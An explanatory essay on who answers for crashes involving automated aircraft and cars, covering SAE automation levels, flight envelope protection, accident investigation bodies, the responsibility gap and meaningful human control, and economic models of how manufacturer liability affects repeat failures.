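# Who answers for the errors of automated aircraft and cars, and whether their design stops failures from repeating

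## What control, accountability and repeat failure mean

Pilots and drivers now share much of their work with computers. In a modern airliner, software moves the surfaces on the wings and tail in response to the pilot's controls, and may limit how far those surfaces move. In many new cars, software steers and brakes while the driver watches. When such a system fails, someone has to answer for the harm, and someone has to make sure it does not happen again. Lawyers, engineers, accident investigators and philosophers have worked on these two tasks, often using different words for the same thing.

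Suppose a woman is driving on a highway with her car's steering and braking automation switched on. Her job is to watch the road. Traffic ahead has stopped, and the car brakes too late. She notices about a second before impact and also brakes too late. The car hits the last vehicle in the queue and injures the man inside.

Several parties might have to answer for this invented crash. The driver was supposed to be watching. The carmaker decided when the system would brake, how it would respond to an inattentive driver, and what the advertising promised. A supplier may have built the sensor or written the software that missed the stopped traffic. If the driver was working, her employer may have to pay for her mistakes. An insurer will probably pay something regardless of who is at fault. The regulator let the car stay on sale. The computer controlled the braking, but a court cannot fine or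 imprison it.

### How a person and a machine divide control

The allocation of control is the division of tasks and final authority between a person and an automated system. One can have a task while the other has final authority over it. In the invented crash, the car had the task of braking, but the driver had final authority because she could have pressed the pedal at any moment.

The common vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has turned these into a public chart, *Levels of Automation*, which shows the job of the person in the driver's seat at each level.

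| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in as needed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, until it asks for help | Takes over on request |
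| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives, within limited areas | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere | Rides |

Most disputes about blame concern Levels 2 and 4. Level 2 is what people usually mean by driver assistance, although SAE gives that name to Level 1. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is a supervising human, someone who watches an automated system and whom its designers expect to take over when it fails. The SAE chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) counts that person as driving even with both feet off the pedals.

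In Level 4 (driverless) operation, the automated system does all the driving and nobody in the vehicle has to take over. Someone elsewhere may send the vehicle guidance when it gets stuck, which the industry calls remote assistance, but the system still does the driving. NHTSA tells car buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention, so for now people there encounter Level 4 vehicles as passengers in a company's fleet or as pedestrians nearby.

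An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 on the exit ramp. After a crash, someone has to establish from the data which level applied. The scheme also defines each person's role by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they do. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

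The levels therefore state what engineers expect of people. They don't show that people can meet that expectation, and they don't determine who pays when people can't. NHTSA's consumer chart describes the Level 2 driver as "fully responsible" for driving, but the chart isn't binding on courts.

Aircraft designers have had to decide whether a computer should be able to overrule the pilot. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) describes every aircraft's flight envelope as a set of limits on speed, pitch, bank and the angle at which the wing meets the air. An aircraft that exceeds these limits may become uncontrollable or break. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, so designers can write the limits into software.

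A hard limit is one the pilot cannot override while it is active. Airbus uses hard limits. According to *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2017), its software limits the bank angle to 67 degrees and the pitch to between 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down. With flaps and landing gear retracted, it also limits the load on the aircraft to 2.5g, or two and a half times its weight. A soft limit warns or resists the pilot, who can still override it. Boeing prefers soft limits, which give way if the pilot applies enough extra force to the controls.

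The usual argument for soft limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull past 2.5g, even to 5g if necessary (Aviation Today, 1999). Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, said that too much g may damage the structure, but hitting the ground damages it more. The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get the most the aircraft can safely give, without having to judge where the limit is.

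Airbus also reports an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and those generations differ from older aircraft in many other ways. It also isn't evidence that hard limits work better than soft ones, because Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft.

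Airbus' protections keep working after any single system failure, but several failures can disable some or all of them. Lombaerts and colleagues note that in one degraded mode, called alternate law, the limits on bank and on the wing's angle to the air disappear and only the load limit remains. The limits are also fixed, so when ice lowers the angle at which a wing stalls, the software does not lower its limit to match. A crew can therefore lose the protection, or have less of it than they believe, just when the flight has become difficult.

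The choice between hard and soft limits also affects who has to answer for the result. A pilot who pushes through a soft limit and overstresses the wing made that decision. If a hard limit keeps an aircraft from climbing steeply enough to clear a ridge, the decision was made years earlier by engineers, for every crew.

### What it means to answer for a crash

Accountability means having to explain a failure and bear its consequences. Those consequences take several forms, each with its own test.

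People can assign moral blame without a court. They blame someone they think knew or should have known what was going wrong and could have prevented it. Negligence is the legal form of carelessness. The injured person sues and must show that the other party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. If the claim succeeds, the injured person receives a payment. Product liability applies to the maker or seller of a defective product. In many legal systems, the injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, only that the product's manufacture, design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the harm.

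Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The state prosecutes and needs much stronger proof, and for serious charges the court usually looks for recklessness or a gross departure from reasonable care. The penalty may be prison. A regulator's repair order differs from all of these because it is meant to prevent future harm. The regulator has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk, but not that anybody behaved badly. The duty to repair covers every vehicle with the defect, including those that have never crashed.

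All of these could follow from the invented crash, and they may fall on different parties. A prosecutor might charge the driver because she looked away for several seconds. The injured man might sue the carmaker over a design that let her look away, and a jury might split the damages between the two. The regulator might press the carmaker to change the software in half a million cars. Her neighbours might blame her alone. These outcomes are consistent with one another because a driver can be careless in a car with a defective design.

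Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, draw on the work of Widen and Koopman and find no clear basis in negligence or product liability for dividing responsibility for a Level 2 crash between the human driver and the computer. They also object that Level 2 drivers remain legally and morally responsible without the information, training and control they need. Their paper is conceptual and sets out to show how drivers are vulnerable, so it does not measure how often courts punish drivers who could have done little to prevent a crash.

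Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Philosophers also worry about a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person had the control and knowledge usually required for responsibility. Some legislatures have tried to prevent both problems with statutes that name a responsible party in advance.

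### How a failure repeats

A repeat failure is one that comes back, and it can do so in three ways:

- **In the same design.** A second car of the same model brakes too late for stopped traffic, for the same reason.
- **In another design with the same weakness.** A rival company's car, with its own software, also misses stopped vehicles at highway speed.
- **After a remedy.** The carmaker sends out a software update, declares the defect fixed, and an updated car runs into a stopped truck.

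Software makes a failure more likely to recur within one design, but also easier to stop. When a whole fleet runs shared software, every vehicle has the same flaw from the first day, and one good update can remove it from all of them. Recurrence across companies is harder to catch because no single maker sees both crashes, so someone outside has to compare them. A remedy is the change, often a software update, that should remove a safety defect. If it fails, the failure is discovered only if someone keeps checking after the maker has announced the fix.

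Calling a failure a repeat takes some judgement, because two cars that brake too late may share a cause or only an outcome. If a dirty sensor caused the first crash and a programming error caused the second, the fix for one will not prevent the other.

### Who does what after an accident

Three sorts of institution step in, and they have different aims. Safety investigators look for causes, regulators see to repairs, and courts assign fault.

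The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for aviation accident investigations in Annex 13 to the 1944 convention on international civil aviation. The annex is now in its thirteenth edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). The country where an accident happens must investigate it through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The investigation's sole aim is to prevent accidents, and it must stay separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. Under Annex 13, "causes" do not imply fault or civil or criminal liability, so an investigator can list a pilot's action as a cause of a crash without having found that the pilot did anything wrong. The thirteenth edition also extends the annex to certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026.

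Annex 13 also restricts other uses of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, because people who expect their words to be used in a trial may stop talking to investigators, and the lessons are then lost. The separation does not protect an inquiry from every kind of pressure. In March 2026 ICAO adopted changes on conflicts of interest, to apply from November 2028, because some countries had ended investigations early or handed them to other bodies. Some of those cases never produced a final report.

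In France, for example, a fatal accident leads to two separate inquiries, one run by the BEA, the safety investigation bureau, and the other directed by a prosecutor. BEA's *Safety Investigation / Judicial Investigation* describes the BEA's aim as safer flying and the prosecutor's as determining fault, which may lead to convictions. The two inquiries share evidence such as the flight recorders, which the judicial authorities seal and then hand to the BEA to read out. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the BEA's director, Troadec, had to contend with public confusion between the two inquiries after the loss of Air France flight 447.

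The American counterpart is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it determines the "probable cause" of an accident and issues safety recommendations, but does not determine rights, liabilities or blame. Its duties include investigating accidents that it judges to involve "problems of a recurring nature". Unlike Annex 13, the NTSB's mandate extends to road crashes, though the board investigates only a small share of them. By April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases involving developmental automated driving systems and two open cases involving vehicles of the driverless taxi company Waymo.

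Investigators can recommend a repair, but only regulators can require it. The main aircraft regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approve a design before airlines can fly it. When a danger turns up later, they issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or restrict every aircraft of the type. An airline that ignores the directive may not legally fly the aircraft.

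American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA deals with defects mostly after sale, through recalls. The maker must tell owners about a safety defect and fix it free of charge, though a private owner can generally ignore the recall notice. NHTSA regulates the vehicle, while the states regulate the human driver and the operation of vehicles on the road. After the invented crash, NHTSA would deal with the braking software, and the woman's state would deal with her licence.

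NHTSA rarely orders a recall outright. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that in 2019 the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 formal investigations, because makers often agreed to a recall after discussions. The maker also picks the remedy. NHTSA usually accepts that choice and cannot impose a different one without a hearing, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part III Navigating NHTSA*.

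If the repair seems not to have worked, NHTSA opens a recall query, which is an investigation into the remedy itself. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for these investigations. They tend to begin after the failure has already repeated, because they usually follow a complaint from an owner whose repaired vehicle has failed again.

Courts have a narrower task than accident investigators. A civil court decides whether one party owes another money, and a criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, but neither has to work out how to prevent the next crash. In the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions*, no part of an NTSB Board accident report, including its finding of probable cause, may be used as evidence in a suit for damages, though the investigators' factual reports may be. A jury can therefore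 see much of what the investigators saw about the car's braking and the driver's last few seconds, but must decide for itself who was at fault.

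## Theories of who is responsible when control is shared

Philosophers disagree about who is responsible for a crash when software did part of the driving. Some expect a responsibility gap, with nobody to blame, while others expect the nearest human to become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had limited control over.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The instructions for use, whether written or just understood, mark where the user's responsibility ends and the maker's begins. They describe how the product will behave, and a user who can predict a product can control it.

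A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Imagine a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer wrote a sensible learning method, and the rover relied on records it gathered after landing. Matthias's argument can be put in four steps:

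1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. Such machines will therefore cause some harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled.
4. Nobody is responsible for that harm, and it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator for it.

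He adds that society won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work. So the gap will not go away by itself, and morality and law have to deal with it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so its maker can test it but cannot tell from the weights what it will do. Some systems learn by trial and error, which makes errors part of the design. A human supervisor may not help if the machine has more information or acts faster. Matthias also argues that statistics are not enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not tell anyone what a particular lift will do at a given time.

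The responsibility gap is narrower for cars if their software changes only when the maker sends an update. Such a car doesn't learn on the road, and the maker can test each version before release, though testing won't reveal every mistake. But *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a gap can arise even without learning. A single car may depend on its driver, its maker, a software supplier, a machine-learning firm, a standards agency and the authority that licensed the driver. Each may contribute to a crash that none of them could have predicted alone. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands", and it existed before computers.

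### Three ways to shrink the gap

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift may be responsible for selling it if the manual does not properly warn of its dangers, even if the maker is not responsible for what the lift does on a given day. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci build on this idea, arguing that a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, is culpable for that decision, and so is the official who allows it. This seems a good answer to the point about statistics, because people can be careless about crashes in general without foreseeing a particular one, just as a drunk driver doesn't know whom they will hit.

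It doesn't cover every case, however. Suppose the company tested the car thoroughly, disclosed its limits and had good reason to think it safer than a human driver, but someone still dies. The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be culpable here, and compare the case to a bridge that collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. They think a society can tolerate this if it keeps the risk of failure as low as technology allows and minimises the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry that letting engineers decide what is technologically feasible would in effect let them decide when they are to blame.

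Another theory is that everyone who shaped the machine shares responsibility. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) treats a computer's actions as an extension of the people who designed it, so there is always a human actor. This is a useful corrective to talk of cars "deciding" things. But people can contribute to an error without doing anything wrong. Ten engineers may each have made a defensible choice, and a court that looks for one seriously negligent person may find nobody.

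Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that users of fully autonomous cars answer for crashes collectively, provided the cars are at least as safe as an average driver. They argue that it is fair for users to bear the cost because everyone who uses such a car exposes other people to some risk. Users could pay through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance travelled.

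Charging only the user whose car crashed would single that person out for bad luck, since they did nothing different from the other users. Philosophers who believe in "moral luck", however, think that chance can affect how much blame someone deserves. In Thomas Nagel's example, a driver kills a child who runs into the road. If he was driving carefully, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he was driving slightly too fast, he has a great deal to reproach himself for, even though a thousand other speeding drivers met no child. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that no driver is ever entirely without fault, because every trip puts others at risk. On Nagel's reasoning, chance would then matter enormously for everyone who drives, which they find absurd.

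The collective scheme ensures that someone compensates the victim without blaming a passenger who did nothing wrong. Alone, it would do little to prevent the next crash, because the people paying cannot change the software. Partly for this reason, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin keep some liability for manufacturers. They want it low enough that companies can still develop safer cars, but they would not protect a company that knowingly sold a car with a major safety defect.

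### The worry that the nearest person takes the blame

When there is a gap in responsibility, people still look for someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often settle on the human operator. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. On her account, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

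Elish closely examines what happened in an accident and then how the press and official reports interpreted it. Her two main cases are Air France flight 447 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four that morning, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

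Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story led with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the badly designed control room only at the end. The president's commission described systemic problems, but also wrote in its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet the pipe had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

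Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that public accounts focused on them and overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had created the conditions for their mistakes. Her argument is persuasive about that accident, but two famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

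Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the malfunction. The public also learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when reporters need an explanation before anyone has examined the machine.

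### What courts did about autopilots

Elish and Hwang reviewed American autopilot lawsuits, which began to appear in the 1950s. They found that courts mostly applied existing law to autopilots and kept their attention on pilots and airlines. They had expected designers to become more liable as automation took over more of the flying.

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet. The court blamed the pilot, partly for not using an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had disabled the autopilot by knocking an unguarded switch. The suit against the autopilot's maker failed because the equipment manual had warned about accidental operation. Makers sometimes lost, as in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*,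 where an appeals court upheld a verdict against an aircraft manufacturer because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Such evidence seldom survives a crash, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers.

Federal rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. The certification guidance assumes that a pilot who notices an autopilot malfunction will begin to correct it within three seconds in cruise, or one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure. An autopilot can therefore meet its certification standard even if real pilots take longer to react.

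Courts have also held car drivers responsible when they blamed cruise control. In 1969 a New Jersey motorist, Milton Packin, contested a speeding ticket, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The court ruled that a motorist who hands a task to a device is still driving. Another motorist, Keith Baker, argued that his cruise control was defective, and he lost too.

These cases show that courts can handle new automation without leaving a legal gap. They are weaker evidence that operators took the blame for things they couldn't control. The pilot in *Klein* could have switched the autopilot on. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), where an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger, the appeals court put the burden of proof on the airline, a company with lawyers and insurance that had replaced part of the autopilot the day before. Packin, using 1960s cruise control, could see the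 speedometer and press the brake, so he was in a much better position than a driver whose car fails to detect a stopped truck and gives no warning.

### Meaningful human control

To avoid both a gap in responsibility and a scapegoat, we need to specify what kind of control a person must have. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a human who presses a button whenever a light goes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that such a person may have little information and little time, and may tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

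*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons.

Under the **tracking** condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be a system that would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results on familiar pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

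The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects. The model is again the drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes but whose responsibility traces back to his choice to drink.

We can apply both conditions to the invented crash from the previous section, in which a supervising driver and her car brake too late for stopped traffic. Tracking first requires deciding whose reasons count. The driver's wish not to hit anyone counts, and so do the traffic rules. The relevant fact is the queue of stationary cars. If the car would have behaved the same way until the last moment without that queue, its software is not tracking the reason to stop.

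But the condition applies to the car and the driver together, so she could make up for what the software misses. They meet it if a driver in her position, after half an hour with little to do, would usually notice the queue in time. Otherwise they fail it, even though she has a brake pedal under her foot.

Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system and recognizes their own responsibility for what it does. A driver may know that people will blame her if the car hits someone, but wrongly believe that it reliably brakes for stopped traffic. An engineer may have seen in testing that the software misses stationary vehicles, but think that watching the road is the driver's job. Neither of them meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

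The crash may trace back to a third person, the manager who approved the release. It does if the manager had read the test results, knew how drivers' attention drifts, and accepted that the company would have to answer for crashes. If nobody met all three conditions, the car was outside meaningful human control on the day it went on sale. The theory is useful here because it lets someone find the problem before anyone is hurt.

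This account of meaningful human control is also demanding and rather vague. It does not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and people who accept both of its conditions may still disagree about which reasons are relevant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still contested among lawyers.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate mistakenly treats responsibility as a single thing. They distinguish four kinds, each of which can be absent while the others remain. The right-hand column applies them to the invented crash.

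| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the invented crash |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | The driver had no time to react, and no engineer could have predicted the error |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions and reasons to one another | The engineers cannot tell the injured man why the car ignored the queue |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to the public | The regulator cannot explain why the car was on sale, because the maker holds the data |
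| Active responsibility | People aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Everyone at the company assumes that inattentive drivers are someone else's problem |

Active responsibility bears most directly on whether a failure repeats, because it concerns what people do before the next crash. Requiring companies to pay damages won't produce it alone, since a large company may find it easier to pay than to change a design. Making the software explainable isn't enough either, because an expert who can reconstruct an error months later may have been unable to predict it.

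The authors argue that meaningful human control would help with all four gaps. They say that the company and the state's authorities deserve some of the blame, alongside the operator, for the 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car hit a pedestrian. They only sketch their proposal and leave it to later work to show how well it would close the gaps in practice.

### Should responsibility ever exceed control?

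Elish's idea of misplaced blame relies on the principle that people should be held responsible only to the extent that they could control the outcome. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin give the best argument for it. They argue that when a court convicts a driver of killing someone through inattention, it publicly declares her at fault. If she never had a real chance to prevent the death, that declaration is false and the state has defamed her. A duty to intervene is therefore fair only if drivers can carry it out.

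The principle has to count earlier control, though, because a drunk driver is to blame despite lacking control at the moment of the crash. The principle also fits blame and punishment better than payment, because making someone pay doesn't have to imply that they were at fault. Employers pay for mistakes they couldn't have prevented, and users under the collective scheme would pay for crashes in which they played no part.

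Blaming the carmaker more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the driver less. If the driver was reading messages and would otherwise have stopped in time, a terrible design doesn't make her conduct any better, so she can be fully to blame for reading them while the maker is fully to blame for the design. Damages work differently, because when a jury divides them, a larger share for the maker means a smaller share for the driver.

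A more defensible version would limit blame and punishment to what a person had a real opportunity, at some point, to know about and prevent. To have that opportunity, someone with formal authority over the brakes also needs time and some warning.

### Does agreeing to supervise settle it?

A carmaker might answer that the driver agreed to this arrangement, since she bought the car, switched on the system and knew she was meant to watch the road. This argument has some merit. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, and someone who lets software steer has likewise chosen how the car will be steered.

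Elish and Hwang doubt that ordinary buyers can make this choice properly. Unlike pilots, buyers get no extensive training in how the system fails, and they see advertising that praises it. The manufacturer has the performance data and can change the design most cheaply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check reasonably possible. A driver can read the manual and try the brakes, but she can't discover on a test drive that the software misses one stopped vehicle in a thousand.

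Even well-informed consent has limits. By agreeing to supervise, the driver can take on a duty to watch the road, which she breaks if she picks up her phone. She can also agree to pay for damage. But agreeing doesn't make her reactions faster, so if she was watching carefully and the car gave her one second to respond, her agreement is no reason to blame her. The man in the stopped car agreed to nothing, so her agreement with the carmaker cannot reduce what she or the carmaker owes him.

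The hardest case is the driver whose attention drifts involuntarily. Drivers are partly responsible for staying alert, and a tired one can pull over, but a driver may not notice that she has stopped paying attention. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres for human-driven cars, and doubt that an idle user could keep watching for a danger that comes up even less often. Their example concerns fully autonomous cars, and a driver whose assistance system makes mistakes every day may well stay more alert.

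The argument now depends on facts that philosophers can't supply. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, for example, would accept a duty to intervene for as long as data show that it reduces accidents. Researchers would have to measure how long drivers stay attentive, how quickly they take over, and whether warnings or training help. They would also need to find out how often people blame an operator who had no real chance, and whether making the manufacturer pay leads to better repairs. Two people could agree on every principle in this section and still disagree about the woman in the invented crash, because only one of them thinks most drivers would have seen the queue in time.

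## Models of how liability and shared software affect repeat failures

Whether liability leads a manufacturer to make better repairs depends partly on how much of the harm it must pay for. Economists who study accident law assume that a company spends on safety as long as another dollar of care saves it more than a dollar in damages. For society as a whole, the company should keep spending as long as another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of harm. It will spend that much only if it pays for all the harm it could prevent.

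### When a fix pays for itself

Suppose a carmaker's software brakes too late for stopped traffic. A fix would cost $40 million and prevent ten crashes, each of which would do $6 million of harm. The fix is worth making because it would prevent $60 million of harm in total. But if the carmaker bears only a third of that harm, and drivers, insurers and victims bear the rest, the fix would save the company only $20 million. If the company cares only about money, it will leave the software alone.

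The maker will pay for the fix if its share of the harm is greater than the cost of the fix divided by the harm the fix prevents. Here that is $40 million divided by $60 million, so the maker has to bear more than two thirds of the harm. If the fix cost $5 million, a share of just over one twelfth would be enough.

A third is a realistic share of the harm for a maker to bear, since a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault in the Benavides case. The share also depends on how many victims sue. If a maker would owe half the harm in every case but only half the victims sue, it pays for a quarter of the total harm. Punitive damages can raise that share again.

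A maker that bears only part of the harm can also end up choosing a weak remedy. Suppose it could add a louder warning for $5 million, which would prevent three of the ten crashes. If the maker bears one-third of the harm, the warning saves it $6 million, so it adds the warning. The remaining seven crashes would do $42 million of harm, and the full fix would still cost $40 million. The fix would still benefit society slightly more than it cost, but the maker would now have to bear more than 95% of the harm for the fix to save it money.

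Economists conclude that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that isn't liable will do too little to reduce it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to software agents and finds that, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone, the human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

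### Paying damages to the state

Strict liability would make manufacturers of driverless cars pay for every crash their cars cause, even if no one can prove a defect. Many lawyers favor it, but Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that it would leave accident risks about where they would be with no liability at all.

He imagines a world in which every car drives itself and every crash involves two cars, with the same loss on each side. Manufacturers compete on price, and buyers know how safe each car is. In his example, a buyer can spend an extra $1,000 on a safer car. It will meet another car 50 times in a year, and the upgrade cuts the chance of a crash at each meeting from 0.3% to 0.25%. That prevents 0.025 crashes on average. A crash costs each side $25,000, or $50,000 in total, so the upgrade prevents $1,250 of harm and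 is worth buying.

With no liability, the buyer counts only the $625 reduction in their own expected losses and does not spend the $1,000. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the harm to the other car and recovers the money from the buyer through a fee per mile. A safer car lowers that fee by $625, but the buyer's total saving is still $625 because the other car's manufacturer now pays for the buyer's own losses.

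Shavell's solution is for the manufacturer to pay the damages to the state. The buyer's fee still falls by $625, and so do the buyer's expected losses, because nobody will compensate the buyer after a crash.

| Rule | What the buyer saves with the $1,000 upgrade | Does the buyer choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $625 | No |
| Manufacturer always pays the other side | $625 | No |
| Manufacturer always pays the state | $1,250 | Yes |
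| Manufacturer pays the other side only if its car is less safe than it should be | $4,375 | Yes |

The rule in the last row is a form of negligence, and it also produces safe cars. Shavell objects that people would travel too much under this rule, because they would not pay for the harm their extra miles do to others. He also doubts that courts could set the right standard for thousands of design decisions, such as whether a car's sensors should detect black ice.

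His own rule has drawbacks. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, and both sides would gain by hiding a crash, so the state would need the cars' electronic records. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser call the rule "somewhat unrealistic" in *When Engineering Meets Economics*.

Shavell's result about ordinary strict liability is also narrow, because it depends on the people in both cars being buyers who stand to lose the same amount. A pedestrian has much more to lose than the person in the car, who has little selfish reason to pay for the pedestrian's safety. He accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, provided careless victims cannot recover damages. Making manufacturers pay could therefore still protect pedestrians.

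He also assumes that buyers can judge safety. If they can't see a flaw in the software, they won't pay extra to avoid it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the economic literature and reports that the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further manufacturers' care tends to fall short of what it should be.

### Making manufacturers pay for what careful drivers can't prevent

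Shavell models cars without drivers, whereas Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, consider only machines whose human operator has at least some control. They propose that a careless operator should pay for the harm and a careless victim should bear their own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer would pay, even if the machine had no defect. They call this rule manufacturer residual liability.

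In the invented crash from the first section, the driver would pay the injured man if she had been reading her phone. If she had been watching as carefully as the law requires, the carmaker would pay him, and nobody would need to argue whether the braking software was defective.

In one model, doubling the money spent on research halves the expected harm. Suppose $10 million of research leaves $40 million of expected damages, for a total cost of $50 million. Spending $20 million leaves $20 million of damages and lowers the total to $40 million. Spending $40 million leaves $10 million of damages and raises the total to $50 million again. A maker that pays all the damages therefore spends $20 million on research, which is also the best amount for society.

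"Research" here includes safety updates after the sale, which can prevent repeat failures. A maker that stays liable for old machines has a reason to send out free updates, or to lease machines so that it can replace them. The model by Guerra and colleagues doesn't depend on buyers being able to judge safety, because a dangerous machine costs more once its price includes the expected damages. Victims have a reason to sue because they receive the damages. Owners would still use their machines too much unless makers charged them by use.

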